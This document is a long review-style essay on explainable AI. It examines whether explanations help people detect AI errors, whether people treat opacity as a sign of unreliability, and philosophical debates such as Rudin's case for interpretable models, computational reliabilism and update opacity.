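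Harder tasks do not make every explanation more useful. Müller found that saliency maps helped little with difficult images, and in one study they made people worse at identifying similar species in images designed to fool the AI. In another study, people had to estimate someone's exact age from a photograph. A map could direct them to the wrinkles, but they still had to work out the age themselves. Müller cites an earlier review that concluded that explanations help only to the extent that they let people verify the AI's answer. This would explain both the maze results and the poor results for saliency maps.

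Mazes are an unusually favourable case for checking explanations because no clear route leads to a wrong exit, so a complete route to one must show the mistake somewhere. An explanation of a medical diagnosis or a bail decision can be wrong without containing any error that a patient or defendant could recognise. In the experiment with exam problems, finding any wrong step in the trace would have required much of the knowledge needed to solve the problem.

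Explanations can also affect people differently. In Cau and Spano (2025), when the AI was wrong and not very confident, explanations of individual predictions reduced over-reliance among people who do not particularly enjoy effortful thinking, but increased it among people who do. In the medium mazes, too, highlighted routes made less difference to people who enjoy such thinking, although Vasconcelos and colleagues had not planned this analysis. One might have expected these people to scrutinise explanations more carefully and benefit more.

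### Arguments for and against, and other remedies

One remedy for explanations that give only reasons to accept an answer is to add reasons to reject it. The experiment with exam problems offers some support for this. People who saw both sides accepted the fewest wrong answers, although the improvement was small enough to be due to chance. They accepted 57.3% of all answers, the same share as people who saw only the answer, so the arguments did not simply make them more suspicious.

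The model wrote objections to every answer, right or wrong, so the existence of an objection is no evidence of whether the answer is right (a likelihood ratio of 1). The objections can help someone who can't solve the problem only if those to wrong answers are more convincing than those to right ones.

The paper gives an example in which the AI solved an integral correctly. The objections to its answer mostly list mistakes someone could have made, such as forgetting to divide by two, and none identifies an actual mistake. A careful reader might notice this and become more confident in the answer, while another might see only a long list of problems. The remedy could also fail if the model can't find its own error, or if its objections to right answers are as specific as its objections to wrong ones.

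Another remedy is to make people think before they see an explanation, for example by making them wait for it. Vasconcelos and colleagues describe earlier research in which this led people to accept fewer wrong answers, but also fewer right ones. If the AI is usually right, this can leave them worse off.

Steyvers and colleagues tried to match the wording of an explanation to the model's confidence, so that a model with low confidence would write "I am not sure". They simulated this by selecting the cases from their second experiment in which the wording already matched. In these cases, people's confidence was closer to the model's real accuracy and separated right answers from wrong ones better than with normal explanations.

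This made people better at recognising a probable mistake, but the answers they chose themselves were no more accurate. People can know that an answer is doubtful without knowing a better one. Recognising the doubt can still be useful when they can ask an expert or postpone the decision, but participants in this experiment could do neither.

### What average performance hides

Combining many experiments could settle questions that a small one cannot, but most of the combined evidence concerns average performance. Haag (2026), in *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, analysed 27 articles. People with an AI and explanations performed better than people with no AI, but only slightly better than people who saw just the AI's predictions. The second comparison covered 7,706 participants. Studies with a higher risk of bias tended to report larger gains,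 so the real benefit of explanations may be even smaller.

Haag found no significant difference between types of explanation, such as scores for each input and comparisons with similar cases. This is compatible with the maze results, where a picture of the route helped but written directions with the same information did not. An explanation's effect may depend on how easily people can use it to check an answer, which broad categories of explanation do not capture.

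People's average performance can improve without their over-reliance falling. If an AI is usually right, an explanation that persuades people to accept every answer will improve their performance. The table below illustrates this with four groups from the experiment with exam problems. It uses the R and W calculated for each group and assumes that they would stay the same if the AI were right more or less often.

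| Correct judgements | AI right 25% of the time | AI right 50% of the time | AI right 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 50% | 54% | 59% |
| Reasoning trace | 53% | 60% | 73% |
| One-sided explanation | 50% | 58% | 72% |
| Arguments for and against | 57% | 60% | 66% |
| Accepting every answer | 25% | 50% | 90% |

If an AI were right 90% of the time, people would judge its answers more accurately with one-sided explanations than with arguments for and against, even though the one-sided explanations led them to accept more wrong answers. People would do best by accepting every answer. In practice, they would probably notice that the AI was usually right and accept more of its answers. Even so, an experiment with an accurate AI can make a persuasive explanation look helpful, so researchers need to report results for right and wrong answers separately.

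The best choice also depends on how much harm each mistake does. Rejecting a correct film recommendation and accepting a wrong one both do little harm. A doctor who accepts a wrong diagnosis may do far more harm than one who orders an unnecessary second test, so doctors might reasonably accept a lower average in exchange for a lower W.

### When the answer is right but the account is wrong

These experiments, too, score people on the answer or the task, so a person counts as successful even if they accepted a right answer because of a false explanation of how the AI reached it.

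The experiment with exam problems comes close to testing whether people notice a false account. After judging each answer, participants said whether the explanation had helped them understand how the model reached it. They said yes for 83% of the one-sided explanations and 57% of the reasoning traces. But a different model had written the one-sided explanations afterwards, using only the problem and DeepSeek-R1's answer, so it had no information about how DeepSeek-R1 reached that answer.

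The one-sided explanations could still have matched DeepSeek-R1's method by coincidence, since many problems have a standard solution. The traces may also have been unfaithful, and Levy and colleagues found that people misread them. Participants may have rated an explanation as helpful because they had just accepted the answer. Even so, they felt they understood most when given explanations that could not have reported the model's actual process.

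The paper also cites an experiment by Sharma and colleagues in which people saw language-model responses one at a time and rated those with unfaithful explanations as no less trustworthy than those with genuine ones. *Imperfections of XAI* (2025) gave some of its 136 participants incorrect explanations. It measured how these affected participants' reliance and decisions, but not whether participants could identify a false account of the model.

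An explanation can reliably prevent over-reliance and still be false about how the AI reached its answer. Suppose an AI chooses among a maze's possible exits by a crude rule, such as picking the one nearest a corner, and another program then draws a route to it. A route that reaches the exit without crossing a wall proves that the exit is correct. A participant who checks the route is right to accept the answer, but will be wrong about how the AI found it, and may expect the AI to do equally well in a maze where the rule fails.

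## Do people take opacity as a sign of unreliability?

A system is opaque to anyone who cannot follow its inner workings. People are less willing to use an AI they don't understand, and they want more explanation from an algorithm than from a human who does the same job. It is less clear whether they also expect an opaque AI to make more mistakes, because most studies measured something else.

People can object to an opaque system because they think it is inaccurate, because they think it is unfair or unaccountable, or because they dislike using it. In 2013, Eric Loomis pleaded guilty to driving a vehicle without its owner's consent. A court sentenced him to six years, partly because an algorithm had rated him likely to reoffend. According to *The Human Black-Box* (Bonezzi, Ostinelli and Melzner, 2022), he appealed because the algorithm was proprietary and he could not find out how it had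 reached its rating. A person could make this complaint even about an algorithm they believed to be accurate.

In medicine, objections to AI often occur together. According to the Michael Dukakis Institute's *For Patients to Trust Medical AI, They Need to Understand It*, people tend to believe that medical AI performs worse than human providers and neglects their own unique needs, and they feel less able to hold it accountable for mistakes. A patient could refuse an AI diagnosis for any of these reasons.

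### Doctors are opaque too

Cadario, Longoni and Morewedge (2021), in *Understanding, explaining, and utilizing medical artificial intelligence*, argue that people are reluctant to use medical AI because they find algorithms hard to understand and overestimate how well they understand doctors. The evidence comes from five experiments with 2,699 people and a test with online advertisements.

To measure the overestimate, the researchers adapted Rozenblit and Keil's test for the illusion of explanatory depth, which looks for a drop in people's ratings of their own understanding. According to Boston University's *Understanding and utilizing algorithmic-based healthcare services* (2020), participants read that either a dermatologist or an algorithm would examine scans of their skin for cancer, and rated how well they understood the process before and after writing an explanation of it. A poster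 on an earlier version of the research, by Cadario (2020), gives the average ratings on a scale from 1 to 7:

| | Before explaining | After explaining | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor | 5.08 | 4.52 | 0.56 |
| Algorithm | 3.99 | 3.83 | 0.16 |

Only the drop for doctors was statistically significant. After writing the explanation, people still felt they understood doctors better, and some of that difference may be justified, since many people have watched a doctor examine a mole. The ratings show that people changed their minds about how well they understood, but don't measure their actual understanding.

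Two further experiments tested whether understanding affects willingness to use a service. Some participants first saw a diagram of how the doctor or the algorithm makes a diagnosis. One diagram showed an algorithm comparing a photograph of a mole with libraries of harmless and cancerous moles. Without a diagram, people were less willing to use the algorithm than the doctor, by 0.57 points in one experiment and 1.08 in the other. With a diagram, the differences were 0.01 and 0.58. The difference shrank because people became more willing to use the algorithm, not less willing to use the doctor.

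The advertisements were for a real skin cancer app. One stated that the algorithm checks whether moles are cancerous, and 3.29% of the people who saw it clicked. The other stated that the algorithm checks how similar moles are to cancerous ones in shape, size and colour, and 6.36% clicked. This suggests that explanations affect what people do as well as how they answer questionnaires, although clicking on an advertisement does not show that someone would trust a diagnosis. The second advertisement was also more specific, which may have attracted people for other reasons.

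Cadario and colleagues measured how well people felt they understood the algorithm. A convincing diagram that misdescribed the algorithm might therefore have made people just as willing to use it as an accurate diagram would.

### Why people feel they understand other people

Bonezzi and colleagues found the same illusion for other kinds of decision. In three experiments with about 400 people each, some participants considered a judge estimating whether a prisoner will reoffend, a recruiter evaluating video interviews, or a radiologist reading scans. Others considered an algorithm doing the same task. Half rated their understanding straight away, and half rated it after trying to explain the process in detail.

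| Decision-maker | Rating without explaining first | Rating after explaining | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge | 5.35 | 3.22 | 2.13 |
| Algorithm for the same task | 3.96 | 3.03 | 0.93 |
| Recruiter | 5.92 | 3.74 | 2.18 |
| Algorithm for the same task | 4.15 | 2.94 | 1.21 |
| Radiologist | 4.69 | 2.94 | 1.75 |
| Algorithm for the same task | 3.17 | 2.61 | 0.56 |

People also overestimated their understanding of algorithms, but only about a third to a half as much as for humans. Trying to explain brought the two ratings much closer together. The difference in how explaining affected the two ratings accounted for about 2% to 3% of the variation left after the other factors (partial eta squared of 0.02 to 0.03), so individual ratings also varied for many other reasons.

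Bonezzi and colleagues argue that people project their own reasoning onto other people more than onto algorithms, because they see algorithms as less similar to themselves. For example, someone who wonders how a judge estimates risk imagines how they would do it and assumes the judge does something similar.

Two experiments, each with 400 people, tested this idea. In one, participants read either that estimating the risk of reoffending is easy and ordinary people are good at it, or that it is very difficult and ordinary people are bad at it. This changed how well they felt they understood their own way of judging the risk. In the other, some participants first wrote about what made them different from a radiologist or an algorithm. Everyone then rated their understanding before and after an explanation, and the drop between the two ratings measured the illusion:

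| What participants read or did first | Drop for the human | Drop for the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Read that judging the risk is easy | 1.38 | 0.72 |
| Read that judging the risk is difficult | 0.48 | 0.91 |
| Did not write about differences | 1.06 | 0.51 |
| Wrote about differences | 0.36 | 0.65 |

Each change reduced the illusion about the human by about half a standard deviation (d = 0.52 and 0.53) but had no significant effect on the illusion about the algorithm. In the first experiment, people's understanding of their own judgement also correlated more strongly with their understanding of the judge's (0.76) than with their understanding of the algorithm's (0.48).

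These results fit projection well, but other explanations are possible. People who read that a task is easy may reasonably conclude that a judge's method is simple. People who write about how they differ from a radiologist may remember that radiologists have years of training. Bonezzi and colleagues expect projection to be only one of several causes, because some of the illusion remained when they disrupted projection.

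### Who should have to explain a decision

In the *Supplemental Materials for The Human Black-Box*, Bonezzi and colleagues report three experiments on accountability. The 602 participants rated whether a decision-maker should have to explain what information it used and how it weighted that information.

| Decision | Demand for explanation from a human | From an algorithm | Difference in standard deviations (d) |
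|---|---|---|---|
| Estimating a defendant's risk | 5.17 | 5.79 | 0.59 |
| Evaluating job applicants | 4.73 | 5.66 | 0.73 |
| Diagnosing from scans | 5.43 | 5.77 | 0.36 |

People wanted more explanation from algorithms than from humans, but they wanted a lot from both, since every average was above the scale's midpoint of 4. These averages don't show whether algorithms should have to meet a higher standard.

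In another experiment in the supplement, 300 people imagined that a recruiter or an algorithm had rejected their job application, then rated how much they would trust the decision. Average trust was 4.05 out of 7 for the recruiter and 2.88 for the algorithm. A statistical analysis attributed 0.44 points of this difference to people's feeling that they understood the recruiter better, and left 0.74 points unexplained. So this feeling may account for more than a third of the difference, but apparently less than half.

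Participants who wrote about how they differed from the recruiter before giving their ratings felt they understood the recruiter less (4.58 against 5.61) and trusted the decision slightly less (3.63 against 4.05). People may therefore also trust a human less when that person seems hard to understand. However, the trust question does not separate the three attitudes, because a rejected applicant might distrust a decision as mistaken or as unfair.

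### An explanation that nobody reads

Ostinelli, Bonezzi and Lisjak (2024), in *Unintended effects of algorithmic transparency*, found that believing an explanation was available made people feel they understood an algorithm better, even when they did not open or read the explanation. The researchers attribute this to a feeling of empowerment. The effect depended partly on whether people expected the explanation to help them use the algorithm more effectively.

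The false sense of understanding could also lead people to rely on the algorithm without good reason. In the experiments with empty explanations, people at least had a text in front of them, but a "How does this work?" link may make a product seem less opaque even to customers who never click on it.

### When an explanation costs accuracy

People rate explainability as important when they don't have to give up anything to get it. *Public attitudes value interpretability but prioritize accuracy in Artificial Intelligence* (Nussberger, Luo and colleagues, 2022) reports seven studies with 2,475 people in the United States and the United Kingdom. In the first three, participants read about 20 uses of AI and rated from 1 to 5 how important it was that the AI be explainable or understandable. The average rating was 3.70 in a representative American sample and 3.68 in a British one.

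The ratings varied widely with the use. In the first study, the median rating was 5 for reviewing parole, 3 for reporting political news and 2 for organising pictures. Ratings did not differ significantly between AI that decided by itself and AI that only advised a person. In a fourth study, the researchers varied the stakes and the scarcity of resources within the same use, such as allocating vaccines. Explanations mattered more to people when the stakes were high (by 0.85 points) and when resources were scarce (by 0.49).

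Two later studies had participants move a slider between an AI that was completely accurate but not at all explainable and one that was completely explainable but not at all accurate. On average they leaned towards accuracy, and more strongly when stakes were high or resources were scarce, the same conditions that had made explanations seem more important. These factors had an extremely small effect in the larger study, in which each of the 1,344 participants saw only one combination of stakes and scarcity.

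The average answer also leaned only modestly towards accuracy, about a quarter of a standard deviation from the midpoint in both studies' published figures. The slider itself may have pushed answers towards accuracy, because an AI that is never right is useless however well it explains itself. Nussberger and colleagues add that their definition of accuracy mentioned mistakes, which may have made accuracy seem more important.

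Citizens' juries gave people more time and more realistic options. van der Veer, Riste and colleagues (2021), in *Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making*, report on two juries of 18 people, in Manchester and Coventry, who heard from experts and deliberated for five days. For each of four scenarios, the jurors voted for one of three systems:

| Scenario | Less accurate than a human expert, full explanation | As accurate as an expert, partial explanation | More accurate than an expert, no explanation |
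|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosing a stroke | 0 | 5 | 31 |
| Matching kidneys to patients | 1 | 2 | 33 |
| Selecting job applicants | 7 | 20 | 9 |
| Criminal justice | 15 | 13 | 8 |

High stakes cannot fully explain why jurors chose accuracy, because they also worried about the long-term consequences of wrong decisions in criminal justice. Their comments suggest other reasons. In the medical scenarios, accuracy could save a life or prevent the waste of a kidney. One group compared a transplant to winning the lottery, where the winner only needs to know that they won. In recruitment, jurors thought there might not be one best candidate, so accuracy mattered less to them. A rejected applicant could also use an explanation to improve. In criminal justice, some doubted that an AI could judge something as abstract as the potential to reoffend.

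Jurors thought the more accurate systems were fairer in medicine and recruitment, but preferred explainable ones for fairness in criminal justice. They thought an explanation would help people notice biased data and challenge a decision. Jurors asked who would be responsible for a mistake only in the medical scenarios, where most still voted for the system without explanations.

The comparison between scenarios is not entirely fair. The medical witnesses included a patient waiting for a kidney and a support worker for stroke patients, while those for the other two scenarios were people who would use the systems, such as recruiters. Hearing from a rejected applicant or a defendant might have changed the votes. The juries also disagreed about recruitment. The Manchester jury split equally between the three systems, while 14 of the 18 Coventry jurors chose the middle one.

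A survey of dermatology patients by Haggenmüller and colleagues, cited in the review *Toward trustworthy healthcare AI*, seems to contradict the juries. The patients gave explainability more weight (26.6%) than diagnostic accuracy (20.6%). In a conjoint survey like this one, researchers infer the weights from people's choices between options that differ in several ways, so the weights depend on the range of options. If every option is fairly accurate, accuracy will seem to matter little, even to people who would never accept an inaccurate system. The jurors, by contrast, knew they had to give up accuracy to get an explanation.

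### What larger surveys found

Surveys that do not force a choice tend to find strong support for explanations. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *How do people feel about AI?* (2025) surveyed 3,513 people in the United Kingdom in late 2024. Of these, 61% said they would be more comfortable with AI if they had information on how it had made a decision about them. More people chose procedures for appealing against an AI's decision (65%) and laws and regulations (72%). Appeals let people contest a decision, so some of the demand for explanations may be a demand for accountability.

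Busch, Hoffmann and colleagues surveyed 13,806 patients at 74 hospitals in 43 countries for *Multinational Attitudes Toward AI in Health Care and Diagnostics Among Hospital Patients* (2025). The patients generally favoured AI in health care but preferred explainable systems and decisions led by doctors. The sample was not random, so the results may not represent patients in those countries.

Some people who already use AI health apps care less about explanations and do not take opacity as a sign of unreliability. In interviews for *Users' Perceptions and Trust in AI in Direct-to-Consumer mHealth*, several users accepted that an AI is a black box and judged its recommendations by whether they seemed reasonable. One would follow a useful recommendation as long as the conclusion "isn't outrageous".

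### Do people expect an opaque AI to make more mistakes?

None of these findings directly answers this question, because of what the participants had to judge:

| Research | What participants judged | Attitude it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Cadario and colleagues | Whether they would use the service | Reluctance, for whatever reason |
| Bonezzi and colleagues, experiments on demands for explanation | Whether the decision-maker should have to explain | Concern about accountability |
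| Bonezzi and colleagues, experiment on job applications | Whether they would trust a rejection | A mixture of all three |
| Ostinelli and colleagues | How well they understood the algorithm, and whether to rely on it | Felt understanding and reliance, for whatever reason |
| Nussberger and colleagues | How important an explanation is, alone or against accuracy | The value of an explanation when accuracy is known |
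| van der Veer and colleagues | Which system to choose, and why | A preference, with reasons that include fairness and accountability |
| Ada Lovelace Institute | What would make them more comfortable | Discomfort |

The researchers told participants in the slider and jury studies that the opaque system was the accurate one, so the results can't show whether people infer inaccuracy from opacity. But the participants' choices show that many people will accept an opaque system once they are convinced it is accurate.

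Two experiments described earlier come closer to answering this question. In Steyvers and colleagues' experiment, people were less confident in a language model's answers when it gave no reasons. In Nourani and colleagues' experiment, students did not expect more mistakes from an image classifier without explanations than from one with sensible explanations, but they had already seen how often the classifier was right. People may infer more from a missing explanation when they have nothing else to judge by, but neither experiment tested this.

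Another study by Nussberger and colleagues is better evidence that people care about more than accuracy. The researchers told 261 people how accurate each AI was, from 60% to 90%. If people wanted explanations only as a sign of accuracy, they should have rated them as much less important once they knew the figure, particularly when it was high. The ratings fell only slightly as accuracy rose, and even at 90% they stayed well above "moderately important". An explanation could still help people find the 10% of cases the AI gets wrong, so the study does not completely separate the desire for explanations from concern about accuracy.

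Nussberger and colleagues also cite an experiment with an AI that recommended jokes. People who saw the AI as opaque avoided relying on it even when they knew it was more accurate than humans. Their reluctance must have come from something other than a belief that a person would choose better jokes.

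## Does opacity give good reason to expect unreliability?

Opacity alone is weak evidence that an AI system is unreliable, because reliable AI systems are usually opaque too. It can still be a good reason to ask for other evidence, or to choose a transparent system that works equally well.

### The argument step by step

People rarely spell out how they get from opacity to unreliability. *AI, Trust, and Teaming* (2026) comes close, arguing that nobody can use an opaque system with complete confidence in how it will behave, because nobody understands its workings. A full version of the argument needs four premises:

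1. Nobody can follow how the system produces its outputs.
2. If nobody can follow how a system works, nobody can check it by inspecting its workings.
3. If nobody can check a system by inspection, nobody has good reason to think it reliable.
4. If nobody has good reason to think a system reliable, it is probably unreliable.

It follows that the system is probably unreliable.

Premise 1 holds for today's large models. *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (2026) makes the stronger claim that any system based on neural networks is opaque in principle as well as in practice. Premise 2 is true almost by definition. Premise 4 is false as a general rule, but the argument doesn't need it to show only that people should withhold trust. Even that weaker conclusion depends on premise 3, which assumes that inspection is the only way to find out whether a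 system is reliable.

Inspecting a transparent system is often not enough to tell how reliable it is. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, describes a model with three rules. It predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three earlier offences, and for anyone with more than three. These rules are easy to follow, but they don't show how often the predictions are wrong. Finding that out requires comparing the predictions with arrest records, which is equally possible for an opaque model.

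### Not shown to be reliable, or shown to be unreliable

*Epistemic Deference to AI* (2025) argues that users can reasonably withhold trust from an AI that has not demonstrated its reliability. Its examples of good reasons for doubt include opaque training data and a poor track record, but the two justify different beliefs.

Suppose a hospital has two diagnostic systems. Nobody has tested the first, and the second has misdiagnosed 400 of 1,000 patients. A doctor should not base a treatment on either, but the first might be excellent, so it may be worth testing. If the first system disagrees with the doctor, its lack of testing is no reason to think its diagnosis is wrong.

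The doctor may still have reason to expect the untested system to do badly, for example if most new diagnostic systems fail their first serious test. In that case, the evidence is the record of similar systems. The system's opacity is further evidence only if opaque systems have failed more often than transparent ones.

### How much opacity should change an estimate

Suppose that 95% of unreliable AI systems are opaque and 90% of reliable ones are. These figures are invented, but both are high because most advanced systems use neural networks. The likelihood ratio in favour of unreliability is 0.95/0.90, or about 1.06. Someone who starts at even odds should therefore raise their probability that a system is unreliable from 50% to about 51% on learning that it is opaque.

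With the same figures, transparency would be a more informative sign. 10% of reliable systems and 5% of unreliable ones would be transparent, a ratio of 2 in favour of reliability, which would raise the same person's confidence that a transparent system is reliable to 67%.

The ratio can be larger when the opacity is a choice. Rudin distinguishes models that are too complicated for anyone to understand from models that a company keeps secret. A company with a good system has a reason to publish its test results, and a company with a bad one has a reason to hide them. Secrecy is weaker evidence when publication would be costly even for a company with a good system. The figures in this table are also invented:

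| What an outsider learns | Share of unreliable systems | Share of reliable systems | Likelihood ratio for unreliability | Someone at 50% should move to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The system is a neural network that nobody can follow | 95% | 90% | 1.06 | 51% |
| The developer could publish test results at little cost, but does not | 90% | 40% | 2.25 | 69% |
| The developer keeps the formula secret, and publishing it would cost sales | 95% | 85% | 1.12 | 53% |

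Rudin's main example of commercial secrecy is COMPAS, a proprietary tool that American courts use to predict whether someone will be arrested again. She reports that it is about as accurate as the three-rule model. A company can hardly charge for predictions that anyone could make with three rules, so it has a motive to keep its formula secret even if its product works as well as the alternatives. It has no such motive to hide test results, which it can publish without revealing the formula.

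### When a transparent model is available

Opacity can also cause unreliability by making errors harder to find. Rudin worked on a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid. On a fixed set of data, the algorithms' performance differed by at most 1%. The researchers then used models they could interpret to find false assumptions and faults in the data, and the predictions improved significantly.

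COMPAS uses more than 130 pieces of information about a person. If clerks mistyped 1% of these entries, about 73% of the forms would contain at least one error (1 − 0.99¹³⁰). Errors are likely because there are so many entries, but secrecy makes it harder for a defendant to notice that one of them changed the score. COMPAS also does not take into account the seriousness of the current crime, and Rudin suspects that many judges do not know this. A judge who assumes that the score already includes it may give the crime's seriousness too little weight.

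Rudin concludes that people should use interpretable models for high-stakes decisions. Her argument is strongest for structured data, such as age and number of arrests, where she finds that simple models often match complex ones. She accepts that deep learning has greatly improved computer vision, but thinks developers can build some interpretability into these models too. Her argument is weaker where no comparable transparent model exists, as with large language models.

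One of her arguments resembles premise 3. She reasons that if an explanation matches a model 90% of the time, it is wrong 10% of the time, so people cannot trust the explanation and therefore cannot trust the model. The last step does not follow. A model that diagnoses 99% of patients correctly remains just as accurate if someone attaches a poor explanation to it. The poor explanation affects whether people should trust the model only if they had no other reason to trust it.

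The philosopher Krishnan (2020) criticizes the general demand for interpretability. In *The Allure of Simplicity*, Grote (2023) places her among those who see opacity as a problem only when it gets in the way of a particular purpose. *Deep opacity and AI* (2025) similarly argues that the literature has not adequately explained why, when, and for whom opacity is a problem.

Much of the disagreement between Rudin and Krishnan disappears once it is clear what someone wants from the model. People can test how often a model is right without understanding it, but they may need to see how it works to repair it or to know whether its output already reflects a particular fact.

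Another such purpose is deciding which to believe when a doctor and a model disagree. Hatherley (2025), in *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making*, credits Krishnan with calling this the reconciliation problem. The doctor cannot ask the model for its reasons, as they could ask a colleague. They could trust whichever of the two is more reliable, but Hatherley points out that it is rarely clear which one is. A model may do better than doctors across the whole population but worse for the local community or for patients with a particular disease.

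### Computational reliabilism

Premise 3 is false if people can establish reliability from outside a system. Computational reliabilism is the view that they can. Durán and Formanek (2018), in *Grounds for trust*, developed it for computer simulations, which run through far more steps than anyone could check. They adapted a general theory of knowledge by the philosopher Alvin Goldman and define the view roughly as follows:

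If S believes p because of m, and m is a reliable computer simulation, then S's belief in p is justified.

Here S is a person and p is a claim about the simulation's results. The simulation is reliable if it tends to produce true results, so a few lucky successes are not enough. In Goldman's example, a good cup of espresso from a reliable machine makes a good cup tomorrow likely, but a lucky cup from an unreliable machine does not. *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) restates this view and adds that reliability gives people defeasible reasons to use an output, which later information can override.

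Durán and Formanek name four sources of evidence that a simulation is reliable:

- Verification and validation. Verification checks that the program solves its equations correctly, and validation compares its results with measurements of the real world.
- Robustness analysis. Researchers build different models of the same thing and see whether they agree.
- A history of successful and unsuccessful implementations. Programmers learn which techniques have worked in earlier projects and which have failed.
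- Expert knowledge. Specialists choose the assumptions and judge whether the results fall within a plausible range.

Their example of robustness is a pair of simulations of an epidemic in Italy. One represented individual people and their contacts, while the other divided the population into regions and treated people within a region as much more alike. The two produced very similar predictions of when the epidemic would peak. The second predicted that 5% to 10% more of the population would fall ill, and the researchers could trace this to its simpler representation of human contact. Agreement between models is weaker evidence when they share data or assumptions, because they may then contain the same errors.

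Durán and Formanek consider validation and verification strong sources and expert knowledge a rather weak one. They also require evidence that the sources themselves are reliable. This creates a chain of justification, and they admit they cannot say where it ends.

In *Beyond transparency*, Durán (2025) extended the view to machine learning and regrouped the evidence into three types: how well an algorithm performs technically, how well it fits established science, and whether it survives scrutiny by scientists and others. One of his examples is BenevolentAI, a system that searched biomedical research and proposed the arthritis drug baricitinib as a treatment for COVID-19. Other scientists objected that the drug could weaken some patients' defences against viruses. The developers largely accepted this, and later tests supported the original proposal. Durán thinks this debate helps justify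 belief in the output because it established which patients the proposal held for.

### The network that classified people as criminals

Durán illustrates the contrast between his view and transparency with a neural network that Wu and Zhang built in 2016 to classify people as criminals or non-criminals from their faces. They used more than 1,850 identity photographs, about 40% of which showed people who were wanted or convicted. The network's AUC was 0.954, which means that it would score a randomly chosen criminal above a randomly chosen non-criminal about 95% of the time. Durán mistakenly takes the figure to mean that the network classified about 95% of faces correctly.

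Wu and Zhang also retrained the network with random labels, and its accuracy fell to 48%. This suggests that the original network had found a real pattern in the photographs rather than just memorising them.

Under Durán's definition of transparency, a person is justified in believing an output if someone has shown how the algorithm arrived at it and the person has reason to accept that account. Wu and Zhang could point to facial traits such as the distance between the eyes and the curve of the mouth, so belief in their network's outputs would count as justified. Under computational reliabilism, the network is suspect because it has no connection to what is known about crime. Whether someone is a criminal depends on laws, courts and social conditions, none of which the network includes.

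Durán says the example illustrates the two approaches but does not show which is better. The example would be weak evidence for his own approach, because a defender of transparency could also reject the network. Anyone who learned that the network judged people by the curve of their mouths would have an excellent reason to distrust it, provided they knew that mouth shape doesn't cause crime. Durán acknowledges a similar reply in a footnote.

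The example also exposes a tension in his view, because he defines a reliable algorithm as one that is right most of the time but says that Wu and Zhang would lack justification however accurate their network was. A better reason to reject the network is that its score on one set of photographs may not hold for other people, and background knowledge about crime helps us see this. Suppose the network did classify 95% of both criminals and non-criminals correctly, and the police used it on 10,000 people, of whom 100 were criminals. It would flag 95 criminals and 495 innocent people, so only 16% of those flagged would be criminals.

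### Shifting data and silent updates

A track record can also go out of date. Hatherley describes how a diagnostic model can deteriorate when a hospital replaces its record-keeping software, when wealthier people move into the area, or when a celebrity's illness prompts more people to get tested. Developers can retrain the model on new data, but the track record is then that of the old version.

Hatherley uses the term update opacity for cases where experts cannot tell why a new version of a model gives a different output from the old one for the same input. This can cause trouble even if the new version is better on average. Suppose the old version diagnosed 900 of 1,000 patients correctly and the new one diagnoses 930 correctly:

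| | New version right | New version wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Old version right | 860 | 40 |
| Old version wrong | 70 | 30 |

Accuracy has risen from 90% to 93%, but 40 patients whom the old version diagnosed correctly now get a wrong diagnosis. Developers can measure such losses with a compatibility score, the share of cases the old version got right that the new version also gets right. Here it is 860/900, or about 96%. A doctor who had learned when to trust the old version doesn't know which cases make up the other 4%. Hatherley cites research in which updates sharply reduced the joint performance of people and AI until people learned how the new version behaved.

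Better documentation could help, but Hatherley reports that developers often neglect to revise it. Ferrario and Hatherley (2026), in *Update Opacity*, point out that notifying users of every change would overwhelm them, while silent changes would undermine reliance that used to be justified. The European Union's AI Act requires a new assessment of a high-risk system after a substantial modification, but many smaller changes can also affect how much a user should rely on it. Ferrario and Hatherley propose notifying each group of users only when a change passes a threshold that matters to them. Their framework is conceptual, so we don't yet know whether busy doctors would read such notices.

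Computational reliabilism can accommodate much of this objection. Learning that an algorithm has been updated can override an earlier reason to trust it, and Durán accepts that an algorithm may be reliable in one place and not in another. He cites IBM's Watson for Oncology, whose recommendations often differed from those of local doctors in South Korea and Denmark. On this reply, a track record applies only to one version in one setting, and developers have to renew it when either changes.

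Silent updates are harder to deal with, because users cannot know that they need new evidence. Transparency helps if people can compare the old and new versions, as they could with three rules about arrests. An explanation of the current version alone does not show what has changed. Interpretability results can also go out of date, since a feature that researchers found in one version may work differently in the next.

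### Right answers for the wrong reasons

An accurate model may rely on a pattern that does not hold elsewhere. Grote describes a study of models that detected COVID-19 in chest x-rays. Many were highly accurate, but they relied on text printed on the image, the edges of the picture or the position of the patient's shoulders. Someone who saw this could predict that the models would fail at a hospital that positioned its patients differently.

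A test at the other hospital would also reveal the failure without anyone looking inside the model. Grote notes that transparency is neither necessary nor sufficient for a model to work on new data. Developers could train on more varied images or remove the misleading clues, but he doubts that either would be enough in medicine, where data are scarce and there are too many such clues. Some failures have nothing to do with opacity. A model that had outperformed specialists at detecting an eye disease could not grade many images from a hospital in Thailand because the lighting was poor.

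In other cases, the problem does not show up in the track record. Durán describes a neural network that rated patients with both pneumonia and asthma as low risk. The rating was statistically accurate, but it reflected the care these patients had received, while doctors assumed it compared patients who received the same care. If a hospital used the rating to send patients with asthma home, it would remove the care that had kept their risk low. The past record could not show this danger because it included only patients treated in the usual way. Someone who could see how the network used asthma might notice the danger in time.

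This is a good reason to inspect a model as well as test it. But it does not justify premise 3, because people can still have good evidence that an opaque model is reliable under the conditions they tested.

### Who can check the indicators?

A patient cannot read a neural network's weights, and cannot repeat a hospital's validation study either. Durán accepts that people have limited access to some indicators of reliability, and that the indicators can be hard to measure or can conflict. Grote objects that computational reliabilism is still too vague to apply. It has no standard for how accurate or robust a medical model must be, and on one version of the definition, a model that is only slightly better than a poor predecessor could count as reliable.

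Under Goldman's original theory, a patient's belief is justified if the process that produced it is reliable, whether or not the patient can show that it is. Durán and Formanek find this too permissive for science and want researchers to give reasons for trusting their methods. Non-experts would also struggle to apply the theory in practice, because two patients with equally impressive brochures may be relying on a good model and a bad one, and neither can tell which they have.

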